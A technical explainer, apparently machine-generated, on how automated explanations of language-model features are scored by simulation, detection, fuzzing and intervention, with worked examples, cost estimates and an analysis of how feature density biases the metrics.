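# Why scores for automated feature explanations disagree: simulation, detection, fuzzing and intervention

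## What a feature explanation is and how the scoring pipeline works

Automated interpretability research uses one language model to describe the inner parts of another. Each description is a short English phrase, such as "legal terms and court case references" for a part that becomes active when the text turns to lawsuits. Researchers then test each description, usually with a third language model, and give it a score. They use several scoring methods, which do not always agree on which descriptions are good.

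### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers in successive layers and uses the last list to predict the next token. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token.

The text that most strongly activates a neuron often has no common theme, which makes it hard to say what the neuron does. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One hypothesis, superposition, is that they arise because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so gives each concept its own direction,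 a weighted combination of many neurons. This can work because most concepts are absent from most text and so seldom interfere with each other.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It takes the model's internal vector x at some layer and approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction and each fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of that direction on the current token. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero on any one token. Each direction with its activation value is a feature, and the full set is the dictionary. (The scoring methods below treat a neuron in the same way, so "feature" covers both.)

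Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron whose activity is most similar to this feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

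Activation density, or feature frequency, is the share of tokens in a corpus on which a feature is active. Most features have a very low density. In the dictionary of 4,096, Bricken and colleagues found 168 features that fired on none of 100 million examples and another 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, and left both groups out of their interpretability tests. Density depends on the corpus as well as the feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of web text through Google's Gemma 2 9B model and looked at dictionaries of 131,000 features. On average, 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times, a density of at most 0.002%, and 15% never fired. On a corpus closer to the autoencoders' training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%.

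### Why explanations need scores

Dictionaries have grown far beyond what people can label by hand. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the production model Claude 3 Sonnet. The human rating exercise by Bricken and colleagues covered 162 features and neurons, and they called it labor intensive.

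There is also no list of correct explanations to check against, because nobody designed these features, and several descriptions of the same feature can look reasonable. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the page for unit 387 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small lists four explanations. One mentions sports scores, "is a" and the names of teams; another describes numerical values in sports statistics; a third describes a number smaller than the one before it; and the last describes phrases that state what something is. None of them has a score, and a reader of the page cannot tell which to believe, or whether the unit is polysemantic and each explanation describes part of what it responds to.

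### The pipeline

Paulo and colleagues' open-source pipeline is typical. It runs a corpus through the model and records where each feature fires. For each feature it then picks activating contexts, which are snippets of text where the feature is active on at least one token. The explainer, here Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens between delimiters and their activation strengths listed after each snippet. In their illustrated example, the snippets include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer's answer begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". With these settings, a million explanations cost about $200.

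The choice of snippets affects the explanation. Explanations written from a feature's strongest activations tend to be concise and specific, but they miss much of what the feature does at lower strength. Sampling from the whole range of activations covers more but sometimes produces descriptions too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that a 32-token window may entirely miss a feature that depends on a long stretch of text.

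In the last step, a language model called the scorer receives the explanation and a set of other contexts, and uses the explanation to predict something about the feature on those contexts. Paulo and colleagues gave it 100 activating contexts per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. The scorer must have no information about the feature's true behaviour on those contexts beyond what the explanation conveys, because otherwise its success would not be evidence for the explanation.

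A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because the explainer may have missed the pattern, the feature may have no simple pattern, or the scorer may be too weak to apply a correct description (smaller scorers give lower scores). Researchers nevertheless use the same score to judge single explanations, to compare explainers and, averaged over many features, to compare whole dictionaries. A flaw in the score therefore affects all three uses.

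### From simulated neurons to detection and fuzzing

The explain-and-score approach began with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI. According to the class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the team ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 on which a neuron was most active. GPT-4 wrote an explanation, then used it to simulate the neuron, predicting an activation for each token of other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. One experiment suggested that the low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. When the team searched for directions that were easy to explain, the average score in one layer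 reached 0.718, against 0.147 for that layer's neurons.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without optimising for explainability, and researchers soon applied the scoring method to them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) used it on Pythia-70M, a small open model. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from five strongly activating fragments of 64 tokens, and GPT-3.5 simulated the feature on ten others, five strongly activating and five random. The first five features in one layer illustrate the spread of scores. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, an explanation about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no explanation. On average, the learned features scored higher than neurons, random directions and two classical decomposition methods, although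 the advantage had nearly vanished by the final layer. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published a variant that used Claude to write and score the explanations and took test text from across each feature's whole activation range.

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. In July 2024 Juang, Paulo, Drori and Belrose of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, proposed two cheaper tasks: detection, in which the scorer says which whole contexts activate the feature, and fuzzing, in which it says which contexts have the right tokens marked. They estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues developed this work into the pipeline above and added intervention scoring, which tests an explanation against text that the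 model generates with the feature altered. They published their explanations for several Gemma and Llama dictionaries through Neuronpedia. SAEBench, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, adopted a detection test. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a language model writes a description of the feature and then predicts which held-out sequences activate it, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

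### The quantities behind the scores

Nearly every result in this field is reported as one of seven statistics. The numbers in the examples below are invented, except for the 50 and 20 contexts that make up EleutherAI's detection test.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 | True activations 0, 0, 5, 10 and predictions 0, 0, 1, 2 give 1, since scale does not matter |
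| Spearman correlation | The Pearson correlation of the ranks, so that only order counts | True activations 1, 2, 3, 100 and predictions 1, 2, 3, 4 give 1; their Pearson correlation is 0.79 |
| Precision | Of the contexts that the scorer calls activating, the share that are | The scorer picks 20 contexts and 10 of them activate the feature: 0.5 |
| Recall | Of the activating contexts, the share that the scorer picks | Those 10 were the only activating contexts: 1 |
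| Balanced accuracy | The average of the accuracy on activating and on non-activating contexts | With 50 activating and 20 non-activating contexts, a scorer that always answers "active" has an accuracy of 0.71 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5 |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The chance that a random activating context gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one; guessing gives 0.5 | Activating contexts rated 0.9 and 0.4, non-activating ones 0.6 and 0.1: three of the four pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 |
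| KL divergence | How far one probability distribution lies from another: the sum of p·log(p/q), which is 0 when they match | A model gives two tokens 50% each, and 90% and 10% after someone alters a feature: 0.51, with natural logarithms |

Precision and recall both matter because an explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, since it also covers "stop" in phrases like "bus stop". "Stop after don't" has high precision but lower recall, since it misses "won't stop". When researchers alter a feature, they use KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions change. Paulo and colleagues use it to hold the strength of an intervention constant, because a strong enough intervention makes almost any feature's effect easy to describe.

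### What triggers a feature and what it causes

An explanation can describe the text that activates a feature or the effect of the feature's activity on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues held that a useful dictionary needs both kinds of explanation and that the two should be consistent. The Arabic feature fires on Arabic script and makes further Arabic script more likely, so one phrase describes both. More generally, when given explanations written from activations alone, Claude was 74% accurate at picking out the tokens a feature promotes, compared with 50% for guessing.

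What activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes, and deleting it mainly lowers the model's prediction of "s". The connection there is easy to see. EleutherAI reports a harder case, a feature in a Pythia model that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks with no evident pattern. The tokens it promotes are "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. The right explanation seems to be that it promotes female pronouns, but this is of little use to a scorer that has to predict where the feature is active, because the scorer would have to work out, for each stretch of text, whether the model was about to promote such a pronoun. Paulo and colleagues call features of this kind output features. One of their examples makes Gemma produce words related to reputation but has no simple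 description in terms of its inputs.

OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 announcement that its method explained what a neuron activates on, but not what the neuron does. A neuron that activates on periods, for example, could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or could be counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's explanations on both points. It checked whether a neuron activates on all and only the text that refers to the concept in its explanation, and whether the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles that concept. *From Input to Output* (2026) gave each feature an input description and an output description instead of a single explanation, and scored each one.

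So an explanation that scores well on detection and badly on intervention may correctly describe what triggers the feature but not what the feature does. But a score can also fail to measure what it is meant to measure. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a rule that does not use the explanation outscored GPT-4's published simulator on OpenAI's simulation benchmark, which means that part of a score can come from the layout of the test set rather than from the explanation. When two scores disagree, one of them may be wrong, or they may measure different things.

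## How the four scores are computed and what each counts as a good explanation

Simulation, detection, fuzzing and intervention scoring each give the scorer a different task. If an explanation leaves out a detail that one task depends on and another doesn't, its scores will differ even when every scorer does its task perfectly.

Suppose a feature fires only on the word "is" in formal definitions. The test set has ten contexts of ten tokens each, counting every word as one token. Five contexts are definitions, such as "A prime is a number with exactly two positive divisors". In each of these, the feature's activation is 1 on "is" and 0 on the other nine words. The feature is inactive in the other five contexts. Three of these contain "is" once, as in "My sister is late again because the bus broke down", and two do not contain it. Explanation A reads "the word 'is'" and explanation B reads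 "formal definitions", so each gives one of the two conditions for the feature to fire. The calculations assume a scorer that takes the explanation literally and makes no mistakes, which real scorers don't manage.

### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer reads the explanation and some text and predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. OpenAI's method has two versions. In the token-by-token version, the scorer gets a separate prompt for each token, with the explanation and the text up to and including it, and predicts the feature's activation on that token. The prediction is the average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the scorer gives each one. If the scorer puts 80% on 0 and 20% on 10, the prediction is 2.

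The all-at-once version gets every prediction from a single prompt. The prompt gives a few worked examples for other neurons, with real activations, and then lists the tokens of the text one by one, each followed by the word "unknown" where its activation would go. A language model that processes a prompt computes, at every position, a probability for each token that could come next. The predictions come from the probabilities it gives to the numbers 0 to 10 at each "unknown", so the model does not need to write anything. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, which rebuilt this simulator with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and takes the average as before. Since the model reads from left to right, each prediction depends only on the text up to that token. This method needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt. Paulo and colleagues point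 out that the providers of the best closed models do not share these, so a simulator that uses such a model has to go token by token.

The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, with the tokens of all the contexts pooled into one list:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

Here a is a token's true activation, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are the averages over all tokens. Rescaling the predictions leaves r unchanged, but a nonlinear change to them does not. If the true activations are 0, 1 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 1 and 4, the predictions are in the right order, but r is 0.96 instead of 1. OpenAI said that an explanation with a score of 0.8 or higher captures, by GPT-4's estimate, most of what the neuron does on the text that activates it most strongly. A correlation of 0.8 means that the predictions account for 64% of the variance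 in the activations on the test text.

When all the values are 0 or 1, as in the example, the formula reduces to

r = (N·k − m·n) / √( m(N − m) · n(N − n) )

where N is the number of tokens, m the number on which the feature is active, n the number on which the scorer predicts activity, and k the number on which both hold. The test set has 100 tokens, 5 of them active. With explanation A, the scorer predicts activity on all eight occurrences of "is", including the five correct ones, so r = (500 − 40) / √(5·95·8·92) = 460 / 591 = 0.78. Explanation B does not single out any word. Assume that the scorer therefore predicts activity on every token of the five definitions, 50 in all. Then r = (500 − 250) / √(5·95·50·50) = 250 / 1,090 = 0.23.

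B scores as well as it can without naming a token. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* proves that a predictor which gives every token in a context the same value cannot beat one that predicts each context's true average activation, which is what B predicts. To score well on simulation, an explanation has to let a reader work out how strongly the feature responds to each token. Identifying the right kind of text adds little to the score if the explanation doesn't also identify the right word.

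### Detection

Detection scores an explanation on whole contexts. In the version by Paulo and colleagues, the scorer reads the explanation and five short texts in random order, then returns a list with a 1 for each text it judges to have the feature and a 0 for each of the others. The prompt includes worked examples. In one, the explanation is about words for American football positions, in particular the tight end, and the sample answer gives a 1 to a snippet about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and a 0 to one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The scorer receives the same prompt with new texts until it has judged every context in the test set.

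Researchers usually report the result as balanced accuracy, though some report AUROC instead. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC for both detection and fuzzing. The two statistics are equal if the scorer answers only yes or no and a tie counts as half a win. They differ when researchers use the scorer's probability for "yes" as a rating, which Paulo and colleagues suggest as a possible refinement.

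In the example, a scorer with explanation A accepts every context that contains "is", which includes all five definitions and three of the five other contexts. The balanced accuracy is therefore ½(5/5 + 2/5) = 0.70. With explanation B, the scorer accepts only the five definitions, so the balanced accuracy is 1.0. B scores higher even though it doesn't mention the only word on which the feature fires.

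Paulo and colleagues call detection more forgiving than simulation because the scorer does not have to find the token. A good explanation on this test describes the texts in which the feature activates and excludes those in which it does not. How hard it is to exclude them depends on which non-activating contexts are used. If none of the five had contained "is", A would also have scored 1.0.

### Fuzzing

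Fuzzing tests the explanation on tokens, as simulation does, but asks for a yes-or-no answer, as detection does. The scorer reads the explanation and a batch of texts with some words marked by delimiters, and says for each text whether the marked words fit the explanation. Paulo and colleagues instruct the scorer to accept a text only if every marked token is representative of the feature. In the football example, a text with "tight end" marked gets a 1. A text about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked gets a 0, although it is about football.

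The fuzzing score depends heavily on where the wrongly marked texts come from, and pipelines have used two sources. When EleutherAI introduced fuzzing, it took these texts from the activating contexts. It drew seven activating contexts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, marked five correctly, and in the other two marked words on which the feature was inactive, using the average number of marked words in a correct example. More recent pipelines mark some words in contexts where the feature is not active at all. According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 Small have 20 activating contexts and 5 non-activating ones for each feature. In the activating contexts, the runs mark every token with at least 30% of the context's highest activation.

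In the original design, each of the five definitions in the invented example appears twice, once with "is" marked and once with another word marked. Explanation A separates the two versions perfectly and scores 1.0. Explanation B fits every text but doesn't favour one word over another, so the scorer either accepts all ten or rejects all ten. Either way, B scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

Suppose the wrong examples instead come from the five non-activating contexts, with one word marked at random in each. With B, the scorer accepts the definitions and rejects these contexts because they aren't definitions, so B's score rises from 0.5 to 1.0. A's score drops slightly. In three of the five contexts, the mark has a one-in-ten chance of landing on an ordinary "is", which the scorer would wrongly accept. On average it accepts 6% of the wrong examples, for a score of ½(1 + 0.94) = 0.97. Two tests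 that are both called fuzzing therefore rank A and B in opposite orders. Wrong examples from activating text test whether an explanation identifies the token, whereas with wrong examples from other text the scorer can answer from the subject matter alone.

Even in the original design, the scorer only has to judge marked words, not find unmarked words on which the feature should be active. This is why A's score doesn't drop for the three ordinary uses of "is" when the wrong marks are all on other words. A good explanation on this test lets a reader check marked words, which is easier than predicting the active words without any marks.

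A feature from Gemma 2 9B, much like the one in the example, fires mostly on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because" and "this is technically correct syntax". The explainer described it as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal or descriptive tone. Paulo and colleagues found that this explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The explanation describes the words fairly exactly but is vague about the texts they appear in. With the words marked, the scorer recognised them as linking verbs. Without the marks, it rejected contexts where the feature was active and accepted others that only seemed to fit, such as one in which a neuroscientist calls some research a tour de force.

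Another feature fires on web addresses with query parameters, and its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to distinguish marked links from other marked text, while the simulator had to work out which parts of each address the feature responds to.

Real scorers can also fail at the task. In individual features, the EleutherAI team found that the scorer mostly handled correctly marked examples well but failed badly on wrongly marked ones. They guessed that the task was too hard for the model. In such cases, a low fuzzing score may result from the scorer accepting nearly everything, regardless of how good the explanation is.

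### Intervention

Intervention scoring is based on how the feature affects the text the model writes, rather than on the contexts that activate it. OpenAI's 2023 paper reported earlier experiments with scoring explanations by ablation, which means switching a neuron off. The version by Paulo and colleagues works as follows.

1. They collect 40 prompts for each feature, drawn from text that activates it, and cut each prompt off right after the first token on which the feature is active. Ten prompts go to the explainer and 30 are for scoring.
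2. The explainer sees the ten prompts, each with the tokens whose probability rises most when the researchers amplify the feature, and writes a short summary of what the feature promotes. In an example from its instructions, amplifying a neuron after "Given 4x is less than 10," makes the model more likely to continue with "4", "10" or "40", and the summary is "numbers".
3. The model under study continues each of the 30 scoring prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified from the last token of the prompt onwards.
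4. The scorer reads each continuation, followed by a sentence to the effect that the passage contains an amplified amount of some concept. The researchers record the probability that the scorer gives to the explanation as the name of that concept.

The score is the average rise in the log-probability of the explanation when the scorer reads steered text instead of clean text:

S = E_x [ E_i log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

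Here z is the explanation, x is a prompt, i is a continuation generated with the feature altered, and g is one generated without the alteration. E is the average over prompts x and over the model's possible continuations i and g. In practice, the researchers generate one continuation of each kind per prompt. Some phrases are likely descriptions of any text, so if the second term were not subtracted, short and common explanations would score well whatever the feature did.

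In intervention scoring, the scorer reads the model's output and tries to guess the explanation, whereas in the other three methods it uses the explanation to make predictions. The score measures how much easier the explanation is to guess when the feature has affected the output. A good explanation names an effect that a reader can recognise in the text.

To continue the invented example, suppose that amplifying the "is" feature makes the model write phrases such as "a type of" and "a kind of". Explanation C names those phrases and nothing else. Suppose also that, for one pair of continuations, the scorer gives the explanations these probabilities:

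| Explanation | After clean text | After steered text | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the word "is" | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | ln 1 = 0 |
| B: formal definitions | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| C: "a type of", "a kind of" | 0.0001 | 0.0020 | ln 20 = 3.00 |

After the steered text, A is still twice as probable as C, but it was just as probable before, so it gains nothing. C does badly on the other three tests. If none of the ten contexts contains either phrase, the scorer answers "no" to every context in detection and to every marked text in fuzzing, so C scores 0.5 on each. In simulation, the scorer also predicts 0 everywhere. The correlation with a constant is undefined and is entered as 0 in the table below.

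| Explanation | Detection | Fuzzing (wrong marks on activating text) | Simulation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the word "is" | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| B: formal definitions | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| C: "a type of", "a kind of" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.00 |

Each explanation ranks first on at least one score, and every test worked correctly. An explanation that combined A and B, "the word 'is' in formal definitions", would score 1.0 on all three input-based scores, which none of A, B and C does alone. Improving the wording of A or B would not capture what C describes.

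A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature's effect easy to describe, because the model ends up writing the same thing whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, which they define as the average KL divergence between the model's normal predictions for the next token and its predictions under the intervention:

σ = E_x [ D_KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_I(· | x) ) ]

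For each feature, they search for the amount of amplification that brings σ to within 10% of a chosen target. They don't amplify every feature by the same amount because the model may react strongly to one and hardly at all to another. Matching σ makes the size of the changes comparable, but the score still has to distinguish an intervention that scrambles the text from one that moves it to a new subject, since both can have the same σ.

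The explanations in this set-up come from step 2, so they are not the ones that the same researchers score with fuzzing. If a feature has a low fuzzing score and a high intervention score in their data, the scores belong to two different phrases, so they don't show that the same phrase can be good by one standard and bad by the other. The intervention standard is also weaker than the causal claim tested in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which requires the neuron to mediate the model's handling of a concept. Amplifying a feature can make a word more frequent even if the model doesn't normally use that feature to process the word's meaning.

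### Surprisal, embedding and other variants

Paulo and colleagues also propose two tests that take less compute to check whether an explanation separates activating from non-activating contexts. Surprisal scoring uses a base model to compute the probability of each context given the explanation, and again given the stock phrase "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should raise the probability of activating contexts more than that of the others, and the score is the AUROC of this change. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and each context into vectors, and the score is the AUROC of their similarity. Both treat an explanation as a classifier of contexts, as detection does, but neither requires a model to answer a question.

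Embedding can give a low score to a good explanation when the feature depends on a single word. One Gemma feature fires on "plus" and similar connectives, and its explanation mentions logical operators, conjunctions and giving extra information. The explanation scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about the cost of a unit and its installation. It scored 0.43 on embedding because sentences about installation costs, potato bread and an interview with a comics artist do not resemble a description of conjunctions.

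EleutherAI also tried generation scoring, which reverses detection. A model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the researchers count how many activate the feature. This catches explanations that are too broad, because some of the texts won't activate the feature. It can miss explanations that are too narrow. For example, the explanation "stop after don't" would yield only texts that activate the feature, even though the feature also activates on "won't stop".

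### What each score costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the price of scoring 100,000 features on 100 contexts each, using Llama 3.1 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorers. The token counts are per feature.

| Score | Input tokens | Output tokens | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
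| Simulation, all-at-once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token-by-token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The estimated cost of embedding scoring is about $50. At the Llama prices, scoring a dictionary of 34 million features, the size of Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet, would cost about $200,000 with detection and $6.4 million with token-by-token simulation.

The gap is wider in practice than a comparison within one column suggests. On the same explanations, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 with either Llama 70B or Claude as the scorer, while the median simulation score was 0.29 with Llama and 0.33 with Claude. Because simulation gains more from a strong scorer, Paulo and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is between fuzzing with Llama and simulation with Claude. A closed model such as Claude would have to simulate token by token, which makes the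 ratio more than 300 to 1. The paper's estimates do not include intervention scoring. That method generates little text (480 tokens for 30 prompts with two eight-token continuations each), but the researchers have to run and alter the model under study, and finding the right strength takes extra runs for each feature.

### Whether an explanation should work as a classifier

Paulo and colleagues move away from simulation partly because of its cost and partly because they think an explanation should serve as a binary classifier that separates activating from non-activating contexts. They argue that because a feature's activation is zero on nearly every token, a crude predictor could capture most of the variation by predicting zero where the feature should be inactive and its average non-zero activation where it should be active. They also note that activating contexts make up less than 0.01%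 of the relevant contexts for a feature. Telling them apart from the rest therefore seems more important than ranking them by strength, yet in practice simulation concentrates on the activating contexts.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which concerns human ratings of explanations, also objects that most evaluations look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. This effectively measures recall, but it doesn't test whether the explanation covers weaker activations or whether other inputs that match it activate the neuron at all. Detection does include many non-activating contexts, though a test set that is half activating is still very far from a rate of 0.01%.

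The claim about variance holds only under a condition. Suppose that a classifier identifies every active token without error. If d is the feature's density, and κ is the standard deviation of its non-zero activations divided by their mean, the share of the variance that the classifier accounts for is

(1 − d) / (1 − d + κ²)

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* derives that when a feature fires only at one position, a fixed-position rule for that position gets a correlation equal to the square root of this expression. For a sparse feature, 1 − d is close to 1, so the share depends almost entirely on κ. It is 80% if κ is 0.5, 50% if κ is 1 and 20% if κ is 2. Whether a sparse feature is on or off therefore accounts for most of the variation in its activation only if its non-zero activations are fairly even in size.

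Suppose the activations in the invented example are unequal, with 12 on "is" in the definition of a prime and 2 on "is" in each of the other four definitions, which come from contracts. The five activations have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4. The combined explanation, "the word 'is' in formal definitions", still gets 1.0 on detection and fuzzing, but in simulation a scorer that predicts the same value for all five active tokens gets a correlation of only 0.70. A narrower explanation, "the word 'is' in mathematical definitions", picks out only the strong activation and gets 0.95 in simulation, but its detection score is ½(1/5 + 5/5) = 0.60. Simulation favours the narrower explanation because the four activations it misses contribute little to the variance, while detection favours the combined one because it covers all five. An explanation that said where the feature is strong and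 where it is weak could beat both in simulation, but it would get no credit for this on detection or fuzzing.

Which of the two orderings is better depends partly on what weak activations are. EleutherAI found that they tend to be less related to the concept a feature seems to represent, especially in small dictionaries. For example, Arabic script accounts for a larger share of the strong activations of Anthropic's Arabic feature than of its weak ones. If weak activations are mostly noise, an explanation should not lose marks for omitting them, so a test that counts every activating context equally is too harsh. If they reflect a second meaning of the feature, simulation is too lenient on explanations that omit it.

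A separate weakness in the argument is that it moves from classifying tokens to classifying contexts. The variance calculation concerns a predictor that knows which tokens are active, which a detection scorer does not need to know. In the original example, explanation B classified all ten contexts correctly, but its simulation score of 0.23 means it accounted for 5% of the variance in the activations. The argument supports detection less well than it supports the version of fuzzing in which the wrong marks fall on activating text.

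Some of the lost information can be recovered without simulation. Paulo and colleagues draw their activating contexts evenly from each tenth of the activation range, so they can report accuracy separately for strong and weak activations. Explanations written from the strongest activations do worse on weak ones but are better at rejecting non-activating contexts, which a single average would hide. Purity, another score that van der Ben and colleagues use, keeps the activation values. The scorer labels ordinary text samples 0, 1 or 2 for how well they fit the explanation, and the score (average precision) is high if the samples with the highest activations are the ones that fit. The scorer doesn't predict activations, but an explanation that fits only the weakly activating samples still scores badly.

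## Calculations and sanity checks: how feature frequency and density bias the scores

Detection tests contain a far larger share of activating contexts than ordinary text does, so two explanations can rank in the opposite order from how they would on ordinary text. This risk grows as features get rarer.

### Why a balanced test hides rarity

Three numbers determine how well an explanation classifies contexts. The hit rate h is the share of activating contexts that the scorer accepts, which is the same as recall. The false alarm rate w is the share of non-activating contexts that the scorer wrongly accepts. The base rate π is the share of all contexts in which the feature fires. Balanced accuracy uses only h and w:

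balanced accuracy = (h + 1 − w) / 2

Precision depends on all three. Out of all contexts, a share πh are activating and accepted, and a share (1 − π)w are non-activating and accepted, so

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)w)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × precision × h / (precision + h). Substituting the formula for precision and dividing top and bottom by π gives

F1 = 2h / (1 + h + w·(1 − π)/π)

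The ratio (1 − π)/π, which multiplies the false alarm rate, is the number of non-activating contexts per activating one. It is 4 for a feature that fires in 20% of contexts and 9,999 for one that fires in 1 of 10,000.

Suppose that a broad explanation has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, and a narrow one has 0.60 and 0.0001. The balanced accuracy is (0.95 + 0.95)/2 = 0.95 for the broad explanation and (0.60 + 0.9999)/2 = 0.80 for the narrow one, whatever the feature's frequency. For the rare feature, F1 is

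- broad: 1.90 / (1.95 + 0.05 × 9,999) = 1.90 / 501.9 = 0.004
- narrow: 1.20 / (1.60 + 0.0001 × 9,999) = 1.20 / 2.60 = 0.46

and for the common one it is

- broad: 1.90 / (1.95 + 0.05 × 4) = 1.90 / 2.15 = 0.88
- narrow: 1.20 / (1.60 + 0.0001 × 4) = 1.20 / 1.6004 = 0.75

The counts for a million contexts show where the difference comes from.

| Per million contexts | Rare feature, broad | Rare feature, narrow | Common feature, broad | Common feature, narrow |
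|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating contexts | 100 | 100 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Correctly accepted | 95 | 60 | 190,000 | 120,000 |
| Wrongly accepted | 49,995 | 100 | 40,000 | 80 |
| Precision | 0.002 | 0.375 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| F1 | 0.004 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The two explanations have the same F1 when 0.95 × (1.60 + 0.0001x) = 0.60 × (1.95 + 0.05x), where x is the ratio (1 − π)/π. This gives x = 11.7, or a base rate π of 7.9%. Below that base rate, the narrow explanation has the higher F1.

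Switching from balanced accuracy to F1 does not help if the test set stays balanced. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating contexts, the ratio is 1, and F1 is 0.95 for the broad explanation and 0.75 for the narrow one. The formula needs the feature's real base rate, which a pipeline can compute from the activations it has already collected.

The false alarm rate is much harder to measure. If an explanation's true false alarm rate is 3%, a scorer will reject all of 100 random non-activating contexts about once in twenty tries (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). So an explanation can get a perfect detection score on 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts and still have a false alarm rate near 3%. For a feature that fires in 1 context of 10,000, its precision would be about 0.3%. A researcher needs 10,000 non-activating contexts per feature to expect even one false alarm from an explanation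 with a rate of 0.0001. At the Llama 70B prices in the previous section, that would raise the cost of detection for 100,000 features from $588 to about $59,000.

Whether the broad or the narrow explanation is better for the rare feature depends on the use. An auditor who sees the feature fire and wants to know what the text is probably about will be right more often with the broad one. The narrow one is better for finding texts that activate the feature, because it gives fewer than two false alarms per hit, compared with about 500 for the broad one.

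F1 is biased towards dense features. An explanation that fits every text has h = w = 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). This is 0.0002 for the rare feature, 0.33 for the common one and 0.98 for a feature that fires in 97% of contexts. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for all three. F1 is therefore suitable for comparing explanations of one feature, but an average of F1 over many features depends on the features' density as well as the quality of the explanations.

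### Sanity checks on the metrics

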